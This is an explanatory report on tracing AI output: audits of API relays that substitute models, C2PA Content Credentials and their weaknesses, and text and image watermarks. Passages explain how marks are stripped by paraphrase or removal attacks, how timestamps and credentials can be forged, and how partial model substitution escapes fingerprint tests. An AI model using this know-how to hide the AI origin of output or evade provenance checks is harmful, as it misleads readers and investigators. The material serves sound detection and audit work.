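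Their most promising remedy is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can certify which code and weights it ran. In their trial, it reduced throughput by less than 3% when the machine was handling 64 requests at once. But the company running the model has to install it. A relay that substitutes models also has little reason to pass on a certificate that would expose the substitution, so customers would have to insist on one.

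### What audits of relays found

Zhang and colleagues studied "shadow APIs", services that resell closed models in regions where the provider does not offer them. These services use the seller's own credentials and do not document the route to the model. The study found 17 of them in the code behind 187 academic papers. Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested eight models on each of three popular services using LLMmap. This program sends a fixed set of queries to an endpoint and finds the known model whose answers are closest. In 11 of 24 cases (45.83%), the closest match was not the model the service claimed to sell.

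To estimate the error rates, they set up six endpoints, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged the advertised model 3% of the time and missed a substitute 5% of the time. The test from Gao and colleagues had a similar false-alarm rate of 4.67% but missed 18.67% of substitutes. At a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 endpoints serving the advertised model would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so the 11 failures are unlikely to be chance if the laboratory error rates also hold for services with unknown settings.

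It is less clear that the 11 were cheap substitutes. In four of them, the fingerprint matched a larger or newer model from the same family. One service sold as GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5, which a seller has no obvious reason to supply at the lower price. Two services sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this gap is much smaller than would be expected from such a swap. They suggest that a substitute may score nearly as well on standard tests, but another small open model they ran on the same problems solved just 3% of them. The fingerprint match was probably wrong in these two cases, though the services may still have differed from the real GPT-5 in some way.

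Ordinary commercial gateways also vary widely. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on official answers from 24 models and applied them to ten gateways, with 275 answers for each model on each gateway. The classifier recognised 97% of answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 service as GPT-5. One gateway also scored 97%, while others scored 48%, 35% and 13%. The researchers found no disclosure of such behaviour in the gateways' public documents. The percentages don't directly measure how many requests went to another model, since altered settings can also make a genuine answer harder to recognise.

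The most recent audit covers 20 relays selling GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model, Wu and colleagues chose 25 questions that it answered reliably and that at least two of three cheaper models usually got wrong, then asked each question five times. They flagged nine relays for answering differently from the official service. At the worst relay, "Claude Opus 5" got 41% of the answers right, compared with 100% for Anthropic's own.

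Seven of the nine were among the ten relays that charged less than the official price, and two were among the ten that charged the same or more. However, with so few relays, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between price and loss of accuracy across their 24 endpoints, so on this evidence paying more offers little protection.

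None of these studies drew a random sample. Wu and colleagues left out relays that required cryptocurrency, a large deposit or an interface in another language, and Zhang and colleagues chose services partly for their popularity. So the shares they report apply to the services tested and may be too high or too low for the whole market.

### Why a difference does not prove a substitution

It has become cheap to detect a difference between the model a relay claims to serve and the one it actually serves. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask an endpoint to pick from a short list of options, such as numbers, letters or colours. Models differ in which options they favour, so the pattern of choices works as a fingerprint. Asking five questions 50 times each cost under five cents in total. For the four models they studied most closely, the test was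 correct in more than 99.5% of audits when the relay served either the genuine model under standard settings or one of 15 substitutes.

They then kept the model the same and changed the instructions or settings around it. When a system prompt told DeepSeek Flash to answer directly or in lower case, the test rejected the genuine model in at least 99% of audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was rejected less often, but even minor changes could lead to rejection in up to 31% of audits. The test compares whole services, including the instructions and settings around each model. The travel agency's chatbot could therefore fail because of its added instructions, even if the relay delivered the model it promised.

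There is some evidence that relays add or drop instructions. Five of the relays that Wu and colleagues tested reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. Either a long hidden prompt or false accounting would explain the surplus. Four relays also returned attempts to use a tool although the request had forbidden tools, which suggests that the restriction did not reach the model or that something later in the chain overrode it.

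Even a reseller that truthfully names its model can deliver a much worse service than the model's developer does. All three services that Zhang and colleagues tested passed the fingerprint check for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, against 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the sellers had cut the model's reasoning time to save money.

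A different problem arises when a company trains an open model further and sells it under its own name. Gao and colleagues found that their test could usually detect a change after a single pass over 1,000 training examples. The test will correctly show that the product differs from the original, but not whether it descends from the original, which is what the buyer wants to know. Comparing the product with a library of known models may help, because models from one family tend to give similar answers. In simulations with 16 models, Miao and colleagues identified the substitute almost every time, but the substitute was always an unaltered model from the library.

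Passing a test is weak evidence that a relay serves the model it advertises. Wu and colleagues simulated a relay that sent a quarter of its GPT-6 Astra requests to GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper related model, and their method flagged it only 4% of the time. When the relay sent half its requests to Luna, the method flagged it 78% of the time. When they repeated their measurements 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of relay and model had gained or lost a flag. Some relays may have changed what they served, but the researchers did not measure how often flags change when the relay and model stay the same.

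The main limitation for accountability is that all these methods need new answers. If the agency's chatbot gave a visitor harmful advice in March and an auditor tests the relay in June, the audit shows only how the relay behaves in June. Even if the auditor knew that the relay had sent a quarter of its requests to a substitute model in March, that would not establish which model wrote the advice. The relay's records might show which model it was, if they have not been falsified.

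### Resold access

Testing a service's answers cannot reveal whose account a reseller is using. Providers' own restrictions partly drive the demand for resold access. OpenAI does not offer its API directly in China, Russia or Iran, for example, and Anthropic bars sales in regions it does not support. According to Zhang and colleagues, providers' terms also forbid customers to resell their keys. Still, they found that 21 of 92 research projects using language model APIs, drawn from two leading conferences in 2024, had used at least one shadow API.

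Eleven of the 17 services ran on the open-source program One API or on software derived from it. This software manages keys, routes requests and redistributes access, so one person can run a reselling business with it. Fifteen of the services belonged to individuals who did not clearly identify themselves, and four had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues published. When a reseller closes, its record of who requested what may disappear.

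A reseller can pool several provider accounts and spread requests among them. With 1,000 customers and 20 accounts used evenly and at random, each account's log would hold about a twentieth of each customer's requests, mixed with everyone else's. A provider might notice an unusually busy account and suspend it without learning who any of the customers were. A customer's requests might also look harmless in each log even if the full set would have raised concern. A provider can contractually require its API customers to keep AI marks on outputs, but the reseller's customers have agreed only to the reseller's terms.

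Stolen accounts make the log misleading because it records the victim as the user. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on keys leaked through mobile apps and add-ons for AI agents. They also cite a flaw in LiteLLM, a program for running relays, that could expose the keys it managed, so thieves can obtain keys even from an honest operator's relay. Wu and colleagues did not test relays for such weaknesses, and neither their audit nor that of Zhang and colleagues measured how much resold access depends on theft. A provider that traces an AI agent's actions to a stolen account will find the account's owner, and may need the reseller's records to find the person who gave the agent its task.

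## Content Credentials: what a signed record proves and where it is lost

A provider keeps its logs private, but it can also attach a record of origin to the file that anyone who receives the file can read. Content Credentials are the main industry system for doing this. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) writes their specification. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the coalition in 2021, and Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined in 2024, according to C2PA.

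Each credential is a signed block of statements called a manifest. Any change made without the signer's key should be detectable, but anyone can remove the entire manifest, and many people do so by accident.

### Building a manifest

If the image service in the flooded street example signs everything it makes, its software first writes a set of statements, which C2PA's *Content Credentials* calls assertions. One might record that the service created the picture, and another might hold a thumbnail. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, explains that OpenAI and Google use one of its standard terms to declare that a picture is AI-made.

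The software then ties these statements to one particular file. It runs the file's bytes through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing a single byte produces a completely different hash, and finding a second file with the same hash is meant to be infeasible. The software stores the hash in a separate assertion called the "hard binding", and C2PA requires exactly one in every standard manifest. Because the manifest usually sits inside the file, the software has to skip the manifest's own bytes when it computes the hash, and the specification lets it skip some other bytes too.

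Next, the software lists the assertions in a claim, along with a hash of each, and signs the claim with a private key. A certificate identifies the holder of that key, and C2PA maintains a list of the authorities it trusts to issue such certificates. If M stands for the protected bytes, H for the hash function and A₁ to Aₙ for the assertions, one of which contains H(M), then:

claim = H(A₁), …, H(Aₙ)

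signature = Sign(private key, claim)

A validator, the program that checks a credential, recalculates all these hashes and tests the signature. If someone has changed a pixel, H(M) no longer matches the stored value. If they have also changed the stored value to match, the hash of that assertion no longer matches the one in the claim. If they have changed the claim too, the signature check fails unless they have the private key and can sign the claim again.

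The signer can also ask an independent timestamp authority to sign a hash together with the current time, which shows that the signed data existed by then. This is optional, but certificates expire, and a trusted timestamp lets a validator establish years later that the certificate was valid when the signer used it.

When the freelancer crops the picture and warms its colours, the original hash no longer matches. An editing program that supports Content Credentials will create a second manifest with a new hash, a description of the edits and a reference to the first manifest, which normally stays in the file as an "ingredient". Validators can check only the newest manifest against the pixels. The older one preserves what the image service stated about an earlier version. The stock library can add its own statement without changing the picture by attaching an "update manifest", which has no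 pixel hash and refers to the previous manifest. In the best case, the newspaper receives a file with three linked manifests, from the image service, the editing program and the library.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the statements in the record, and that neither they nor the protected part of the file has changed since. The key usually belongs to a company or a device, so the signature identifies OpenAI or a camera maker, not the person who made the picture.

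The signature does not show that the statements are true. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) adds that a signature cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. C2PA accepts this limit in its guiding principles, which rule out judging whether provenance data is "good" or "bad" and restrict validation to checking that the data belongs to the file, has the correct form and has not been tampered with.

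The credibility of a signed statement therefore depends on who signed it and what they could gain by lying. An image service has little to gain from passing off someone's photograph as its own output, so its signed manifest declaring a picture AI-made is good evidence. A forger is more likely to want a manifest stating that a camera took the picture, and has to obtain a signature for it. Someone hiding an AI origin only has to delete the manifest, and C2PA acknowledges in its security guidance that the system offers no protection against complete removal.

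If the newspaper received the image service's manifest, it could answer the reader's complaint quickly, because it would know that AI had made the picture and which company to ask. The manifest would show which account had requested the picture only if the service had chosen to include an identifier.

### Five security goals

Golaszewski and colleagues tested how well the system meets its stated goals. They examined version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators and the first version of C2PA's certification programme. They also carried out the first formal analysis of the core protocols, using mathematical models to work out what an attacker could do.

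In their account, the specification makes only two security claims. Validators should detect tampering with the credential, and they should detect changes to the file outside the regions that the hash skips. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that a system of this kind needs three further properties:

- the signing device and the validator should agree on the timestamp;
- validators using the same version of the specification and the same trust lists should reach the same verdict;
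- a change to any part of the file should be detectable.

They conclude that C2PA achieves none of the five goals. In a talk two months earlier, Golaszewski and colleagues had said that C2PA did achieve its limited goal of making tampering with assertions evident. Their formal models showed strong agreement between signer and validator on the assertions, though not on the timestamp. The cryptography seems to work as long as the keys are safe, but in the later paper all five goals fail because of how C2PA handles compromised keys. Someone who can misuse a trusted key can sign anything, and validators may go on accepting the result after the issuer has withdrawn the certificate.

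### A Nikon signature on an AI image

In 2025 Adam Horshack, a contributor to the website Nikon Rumors, showed that a Nikon Z6 III camera could be made to sign an AI-generated image. Horshack was exposing a flaw, but anyone who used it to deceive would meet both conditions for provenance laundering by hiding the image's AI origin and giving it a camera maker's assurance.

Nikon paused its signing service and announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explained that the pause stopped new users from installing certificates, but that people who already had one could keep signing as long as they did not connect their camera to Nikon's cloud service.

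Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025. About half a year later, Golaszewski and colleagues ran Horshack's image through two C2PA-certified validators. Adobe's tool reported the signature as valid, while Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate, so a picture editor using Adobe's tool would have had no reason to doubt the image.

C2PA makes revocation checks optional out of concern for privacy. When a validator checks a certificate, it must query an online service, whose operator can learn which certificate someone is checking. The specification forbids the older method, in which the validator downloads a list of all revoked certificates and searches it privately. Golaszewski and colleagues want checks to be compulsory and argue that the lists would protect privacy better, which seems right.

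Even if revocation checks were compulsory, validators would have to decide how to treat files that a timestamp shows were signed before the certificate was revoked. If they accept all these signatures, they will also accept forgeries from the weeks before anyone noticed the flaw. If they reject them, honest photographers with the same camera will lose their credentials too.

### Dates, gaps and disagreements

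An attacker can replace the timestamp on a signed file, because the timestamp covers the signature but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. Golaszewski and colleagues did this to a test image, and validators displayed the altered date without any warning. An honest timestamp authority certifies only the current time, so a replacement should normally make a file look newer than it is, which could still help someone present an image of an old flood as recent.

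The regions that the hash skips are another gap. C2PA allows them partly so that people can remove sensitive details, such as a location, after signing. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone puts a photograph's location in one of these regions. The researchers changed it, and a certified validator displayed the false location without flagging the change. They suggest handling such removals with additional signatures. In October, Buchanan (2026) showed in *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* that the gap remained, using a picture of winning lottery numbers that had a valid timestamp from before the draw.

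Validators also give conflicting results, sometimes about whether AI made an image. If a manifest uses a feature from a version the validator does not support, C2PA's specification, *Content Credentials*, allows the validator either to ignore that feature and check the rest or to treat the whole manifest as having unknown provenance. Two validators can therefore both follow the specification and give a picture editor different results.

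Some credentials stop validating over time. C2PA's specification describes a camera manifest that would "remain valid indefinitely", but a signed image from a pilot run by Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. They note that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, longer than some of these credentials lasted.

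### C2PA's response and its certification programme

As of 31 July 2026, C2PA had not replied to the analysis on its news page. Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro both include some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their concerns. They advise against relying on Content Credentials for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures until C2PA fixes the remaining problems.

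The researchers also complain that promotional material, including an Adobe video, has sometimes overstated what credentials can do.

The coalition's supporters and its critics disagree about certification too. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* describes the conformance programme as the result of long work on security levels and testing protocols. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, certification relies largely on what companies report about their own products. Nobody examines the source code, and the programme sets no security requirements for validators.

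The programme does rate products that create credentials, and Google announced that the Pixel 10's camera app has the highest rating. Even that rating has not prevented forgery. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) includes an AI-generated image with a valid credential from the Pixel camera app.

Apple (2026) introduced a rival system in September and criticised C2PA-based products on similar grounds. It argues that a failure anywhere in the editing chain can compromise the record and that viewers cannot detect this. On the iPhone 18 Pro, the camera sensor signs the pixels immediately after capture, before the phone's main software can alter them. Apple also obtains timestamps before and after the picture to establish when it was taken to within that interval. The design may well be stronger, but Apple is describing its own product and few outsiders can have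 had time to test it. The system also solves a different problem from labelling AI output. The picture of the flooded street would have no Apple signature, and neither would almost any other picture the newspaper receives.

### How many published images carry a credential

C2PA reported in February 2026 that more than 6,000 "members and affiliates" had live applications of Content Credentials. Few of the credentials seem to reach readers of online news. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, part of a monitoring project called Metawatch, found manifests on 15 of 6,845 images by July 2026, or 0.22%. The share was 0.09% in May, in the first of four rounds of collection.

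The sample includes news sites from many countries, but IPTC gives little detail on how it chose them. Four of the 15 images came from IPTC's own website. Without IPTC's own images, the share falls to about 0.16%. The other 11 came from seven outlets, including Kloop in Kyrgyzstan and *The Kathmandu Post* in Nepal. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, more than any other company. Thirteen manifests were valid, one had expired, and one no longer matched its image. IPTC says such mismatches typically happen when a website's delivery network recompresses an image.

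These figures do not measure how often credentials are lost, because nobody knows how many of the 6,845 images ever had one. About a fifth of the credentials survived if 1% of the images originally had one, and all of them survived if only 0.22% did. A picture desk learns very little from a missing credential. For example, a desk might receive 1,000 pictures, of which 100 are AI-made. If 30 of those 100 arrive with a manifest, and only two of the 900 photographs do, then 70 of the 968 pictures without a manifest are AI-made. A missing manifest therefore lowers the chance that a picture is AI-made from 10% to about 7%, which gives the desk little reason to print or reject it.

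### What platforms do with the labels

Measuring loss requires files of known origin. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, has run two audits with such files. In October 2025, it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms, and the platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026) describes the second audit, in which Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same platforms. Every platform except Instagram had improved.

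IPTC then found that many labels were missing because companies store the information in two different places and not every platform reads both. Meta marks its AI images with an ordinary photo metadata field, while OpenAI and Google put the same information in a C2PA manifest.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | What it recognised or missed |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Recognised OpenAI's and Google's content, missed Meta's |
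| Pinterest | 67% | Recognised OpenAI's and Meta's content, missed Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | Recognised all of OpenAI's content, missed images from Meta |
| TikTok | About a third | Missed images from Meta |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | Recognised some of Meta's images; seems not to read C2PA manifests |

LinkedIn and Pinterest reached the same score in different ways. Each apparently recognised content from two of the three companies and missed the third, which would give 67% if Indicator made about equal numbers of files with each company's tools. LinkedIn was almost certain to label a picture from OpenAI and to leave one from Meta unlabelled, so its score is not the chance that any given AI picture would get a label. Indicator found that labelling also depended on the device used for uploading.

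Pinterest could not interpret Google's manifests, which were more complex than OpenAI's and followed a different version of the C2PA specification. Although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, it does not seem to attach Content Credentials to what people make with its meta.ai service. IPTC recommends that AI companies use both methods of marking, which would be an easy improvement.

A platform that shows no label on a post may still have the record. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. To someone looking at the post, this looks the same as if the platform had destroyed the record, but an investigator might still be able to get it from the platform.

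The tests also used files straight from the generator, with their marks intact. The freelancer's picture would pass through an editing program, a library and an agency, and the manifest can be lost at any of them if someone takes a screenshot or converts the file to another format. C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok had joined its steering committee, so TikTok's results may have improved since.

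### Recovering a lost manifest

To deal with stripping, C2PA has the image service store a copy of the manifest in a database, called a manifest repository, and give the picture a second link to it that does not depend on metadata. The link can be a watermark, which hides a reference to the stored manifest in the pixels, or a fingerprint, a summary of the picture's visible features that stays similar after cropping or compression. If the picture later loses its manifest, the newspaper's software reads the watermark or calculates the fingerprint, searches the repository and retrieves the copy. Version 2.2 of the specification added a standard way for software to make these requests.

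In the flooded street example, this could let the newspaper find the image service's statement without going through the agency, the library or the silent freelancer. But the recovered manifest proves less than an attached one. Its hash was computed from the original file, so it will not match the cropped copy. C2PA describes a fingerprint as "not statistically unique", so a search may also return the record of a picture that only looks similar. Someone at the newspaper would have to compare the two images and decide whether one came from the other.

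The image service also has to keep the repository running for years, and the newspaper has to know where to search. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* argues that a watermark and a manifest are most useful together, because the manifest can describe an edit precisely and the watermark is more likely to survive a conversion.

Text remains a weak point for Content Credentials. Version 2.3 of the specification lets software embed a manifest in plain text as invisible characters, but a writer who retypes a chatbot's paragraph does not reproduce them.

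### The cost to anonymous sources

Records that help newspapers trace pictures can also help governments identify the photographers. In August 2026, Masnick recounted on the website Techdirt a hypothetical example from WITNESS, a human rights group that generally supports AI transparency rules. A documentary filmmaker uses editing software with Content Credentials because her distributors require it, and she gave her name, email address and country when she installed it. She films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to reporters anonymously. The credentials might reveal who she is, even though she has not used AI.

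Leaving out her name may not be enough. *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems* (McCollum, 2026) compares WITNESS's concerns with the security findings of Golaszewski and colleagues. Some devices use a new certificate for every photograph so that nobody can link two pictures through their signatures. Golaszewski and colleagues showed that other manifest details, such as editing tool versions and the order of edits, could still link pictures to the same device.

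Checking a credential can also expose the person who checks it. Websites that verify uploaded files receive the whole file, its provenance data, the user's IP address and the time of the upload. Even when the check ran on the user's own computer, the software contacted a server every minute, which could reveal when an investigator was examining a file and for how long.

McCollum suggests that expiring credentials may limit surveillance, since nobody could build a reliable long-term profile from records that stop validating within a year. But an expired manifest is still readable, and a security service looking for a source may not need proof that would hold up in court.

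C2PA's main safeguard is that participation is voluntary, so the filmmaker could decline. Declining will become a greater disadvantage if the system is widely adopted. In the earlier example of 1,000 pictures, a missing manifest meant little because almost no photographs had one. If 90% of photographs carried credentials and the figures for AI images stayed the same, 90 photographs and 70 AI images would have none. A picture without credentials would then have a 44% chance of being AI-made, and editors would have good reason to distrust an anonymous witness's footage.

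The conflict is strongest for cameras and editing software. It is weaker for AI image services, because their manifests need to include only the company's name and a statement that the picture is AI-made. The customer's identity can stay in the company's logs, and an investigator would have to ask the company for it.

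## Watermarks: what a detected mark proves and how well it survives

A watermark is embedded in the pixels or words themselves, so it can survive a screenshot or a copy and paste that would destroy a manifest. It is less exact evidence than a signature, because a detector can only measure how far a picture or text departs from what chance would produce.

### Green lists

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a text watermark that later researchers often use as a baseline. A language model writes one token at a time and scores every token in its vocabulary before choosing. Before each choice, the watermarking software computes a number from the previous token, uses it to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, and slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. This makes the model more likely to pick a green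 word when several would fit, but has almost no effect when only one does, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

The detector does not need the model. Anyone who knows the rule for making the lists can rebuild them from the text and count the green tokens. If the text has T tokens, the green list holds a fraction γ of the vocabulary, and G tokens turn out to be green, then:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

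A writer who doesn't know the lists should choose green tokens about a fraction γ of the time, which puts z near zero. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at z = 4, which unmarked text should exceed about three times in 100,000.

If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 green tokens. For a text with 130, z is 30/7.07, or about 4.2, and the detector reports a mark. If someone then replaces half the tokens at random, the 100 surviving tokens include about 65 green ones and the replacements add about 50, for a total of 115. That lowers z to about 2.1, well short of the threshold.

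This calculation assumes one fixed green list for the whole text, as in a later scheme called Unigram. In the original scheme, replacing a token also changes the green list for the next token. Only about a quarter of the tokens are then original and follow an original token, so the green count falls to about 107 and z to about 1.

A stronger mark can survive more editing. The test texts in the 2023 paper averaged about 160 green tokens in 200. If half the tokens in such a text were replaced, about 130 would be green with a fixed list, which is still detectable. Under the original scheme, about 115 would be green, too few to detect.

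Longer texts are also easier to detect, because z grows with the square root of the number of tokens. A text that is 65% green reaches a z of 4 at about 178 tokens, while a 50-token caption with the same share reaches only 2.1. Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of their 200-token texts. They mostly missed passages where the model had little choice of words, typically where it was reciting something it had memorised.

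### Claude's text watermark

Anthropic began watermarking the text of new Claude models in August 2026 and has since extended the mark to some older ones. It uses a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text method. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) describes this method as a kind of tournament between candidate words, in which a secret key and the few preceding tokens influence which word wins. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the choices still look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether a sequence of words fits the choices the key would have produced.

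Like a green-list watermark, this mark can only be embedded where the model has several acceptable next words to choose from. The answer to "2 + 2 =" can't carry it, and computer code generally carries less of it than prose because so much code has to be exact.

Unlike a manifest, a text watermark survives retyping because it is in the choice of words. If the models behind the *Sun-Times* reading list had used one, the list's book descriptions might have been long enough for it to be detected. Deloitte's footnotes probably would not have been long enough, because a citation leaves little choice of wording.

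### Marking a finished picture

Google's SynthID-Image adds its mark after the generator has finished, so Google can use one system for all its image generators, including future ones. A neural network called the encoder makes small changes to the pixels, and a second network, the decoder, looks for them (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025, *SynthID-Image*).

In training, the software applies random everyday changes, such as compression or a crop, between the two networks. If E is the encoder, D the decoder, T a random change and x a picture, the training looks for the E and D that make the fewest errors:

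minimise the average error of D(T(E(x))) and D(T(x)), subject to difference(x, E(x)) ≤ ε

The decoder should find the mark in marked content and find no mark in unmarked content. The limit ε keeps the mark invisible. Engineers then choose a detection threshold that keeps the false alarm rate acceptably low.

An image watermarking system has to balance picture quality, robustness and payload, which is the amount of information the mark carries. A more visible mark would be easier to detect and could hold more information. Google's engineers tested invisibility by showing colleagues the marked and unmarked versions side by side. They wanted colleagues to identify the marked version only about half the time, the rate expected from guessing. Simple logos, sparse drawings and nearly uniform pictures are difficult to watermark because they have few places to hide a mark.

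### Which questions a mark answers

A detected watermark shows that an AI system was probably involved, which answers fairly well the first of the four questions in the reader's complaint about the flooded street. It doesn't show how much the system contributed. Anthropic states that its mark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A translation by Claude carries the mark even if a person wrote the entire original. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that proofreading alone may trigger detection, although Anthropic's explanation suggests that correcting a few commas will usually leave too little of the mark to detect.

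A watermark usually also answers the second question, which model made the output, because each company has its own key. But it may identify only the company, and sometimes not even that. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in Google's transparency work, which includes SynthID. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* reports that OpenAI began putting SynthID marks in its images in May 2026. So a SynthID mark on the flooded-street image would not by itself show that a Google model made the image, unless the payload named the model and the detector displayed the name.

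If ChatGPT writes an article and Claude translates it, the translation carries Claude's mark and no longer shows ChatGPT's part in it. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) points out that a model trained on another model's marked text can also inherit traces of the mark.

A watermark has one clear advantage over the statistical tests of APIs and relays because it is in the original output. An investigator could test the travel agency chatbot's harmful advice itself months later, if the provider had marked it and the answer was long enough.

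A watermark rarely identifies the account. Anthropic's contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the conversation. Gowal and colleagues consider it fundamental that a payload can distinguish content from different actors, so a provider could embed a number that its logs link to an account. An investigator would then need the provider's cooperation to look the number up. No mark can settle the fourth question, who must answer for the result.

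### Compression, cropping and resizing

The freelancer cropped the picture, warmed its colours and saved a new copy. A good image watermark should survive all of that. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) used Pixel Seal, a system from Meta, to put a 256-bit mark into 500 AI-generated images. They counted a mark as detected if the decoder read more than 75% of the bits correctly, since an unmarked image gives about 50% by chance. They then compressed the images, cropped them by 10% or simulated a screenshot. Even in the worst-affected image, the decoder read about 90% of the bits correctly.

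Other designs are more fragile. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) reports that TrustMark, another image watermark, was still readable after resizing in 903 of 1,097 cases (82%). Methods that write the message into the lowest bits of individual pixels preserve the colours well but fail when software distorts the image. Spreading each part of the message across many pixels makes the watermark much more resistant to heavy compression.

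Most of these tests make a single change to a fresh image, but a picture that goes through four handovers accumulates damage. Laboratory survival rates are therefore probably closer to the best case than to the average for pictures in circulation.

### Deliberate removal

Removing a text watermark takes little skill. Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the mark in place, but accepts that a rewrite replacing every word will destroy it. Translating the text with a tool that doesn't add a watermark should also destroy it.

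*Watermark under Fire* (2024) introduced WaterPark, the main benchmark for how well watermarks survive removal. By May 2025, it covered 12 watermarks and 12 kinds of removal. According to Tamim and Khan, its tests detected SynthID-Text in 99.8% of untouched texts but in only 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing. A single paraphrase by ChatGPT brought the detection rate below 30% for every method tested.

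Tamim and Khan also ran an experiment to test whether text watermarks could serve as evidence in court. They generated 30 watermarked texts with each of three methods, had a small language model paraphrase them, and kept only the paraphrases that were close in meaning to the originals.

| Method | Marked texts detected before any change | Paraphrases of detected texts that lost the mark |
|---|---|---|
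| Green lists that depend on the previous token | 9 of 30 | 100 of 100 |
| One fixed green list (Unigram) | 5 of 30 | 41 of 41 |
| SynthID-Text, open-source version | 6 of 30 | 58 of 59 |

The last column rests on fewer texts than it appears to, because each text produced up to 15 paraphrases. The 59 SynthID results come from only six texts, and Google's own system may perform differently from the open-source version. The middle column is troubling because the detectors missed 70% to 83% of marked texts that nobody had altered. Kirchenbauer and colleagues missed under 2% with much the same green-list scheme, using a different model to continue news articles. Detection therefore seems to depend heavily on the model and the task, so a court would need the error rate for the kind of text in dispute. The open-source SynthID detector also flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts (5.4%), far more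 than the three in 100,000 expected from the green-list formula.

Image marks are vulnerable too. *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) tested a known attack on four research schemes and measured the result by AUC, the chance that the detector scores a marked image above an unmarked one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. After removal, the AUC was below 0.1, so the cleaned images usually scored lower than images that had never been marked. A detector that flagged unusually low scores could have identified most of them.

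*PGID* (2026) supports the same conclusion. After a removal attack, the standard detectors for several similar schemes found almost no marks. For one scheme, Gaussian Shading, the share of bits read correctly fell to about zero. Random bits would have matched half the time, so the attack had apparently inverted the message without erasing it. A better detection method recovered nearly all of the marks. Both papers propose new defences, and showing that older schemes fail helps make the case for them. The next attack may be designed to defeat the new defences.

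### The impossibility result

A watermark is "strong" if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without seriously damaging the output. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that, under certain assumptions, no watermark can be strong. As *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises the assumptions, the attacker must be able to judge whether an altered output is still good and to make alterations that have a fair chance of keeping it good.

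The argument is roughly that if an attacker makes many small changes that each preserve quality, the output drifts until it is close to a random choice from all the good outputs the attacker could have reached. A detector that still flagged it would also have to flag much unmarked work, which would make the detector useless. So the attacker must have removed the mark, without needing the key.

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues tested the idea on three text watermarks and on others for vision-language models, and removed every one with only minor loss of quality. They expect the assumptions to become easier to meet as models get better at judging and altering outputs.

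Removing a watermark may still be expensive under the theorem. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and aim to make the most important attacks as difficult and expensive as they can. Even a modest cost could deter a contributor who earns only a share of each stock-library sale. But the cost falls once somebody packages an attack as a tool, and a newsroom guide from the EBU, the European broadcasters' association, notes that people have already built tools they claim can remove SynthID.

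Removing a watermark may also leave traces. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* argues that someone who strips a mark usually wants deniability, and finds that current removal tools consistently leave a separate signal that a forensic test can detect. A picture desk could use such a signal to tell that someone had tampered with the picture of the flooded street, but not to identify the model that made it. Future removal tools may not leave this signal.

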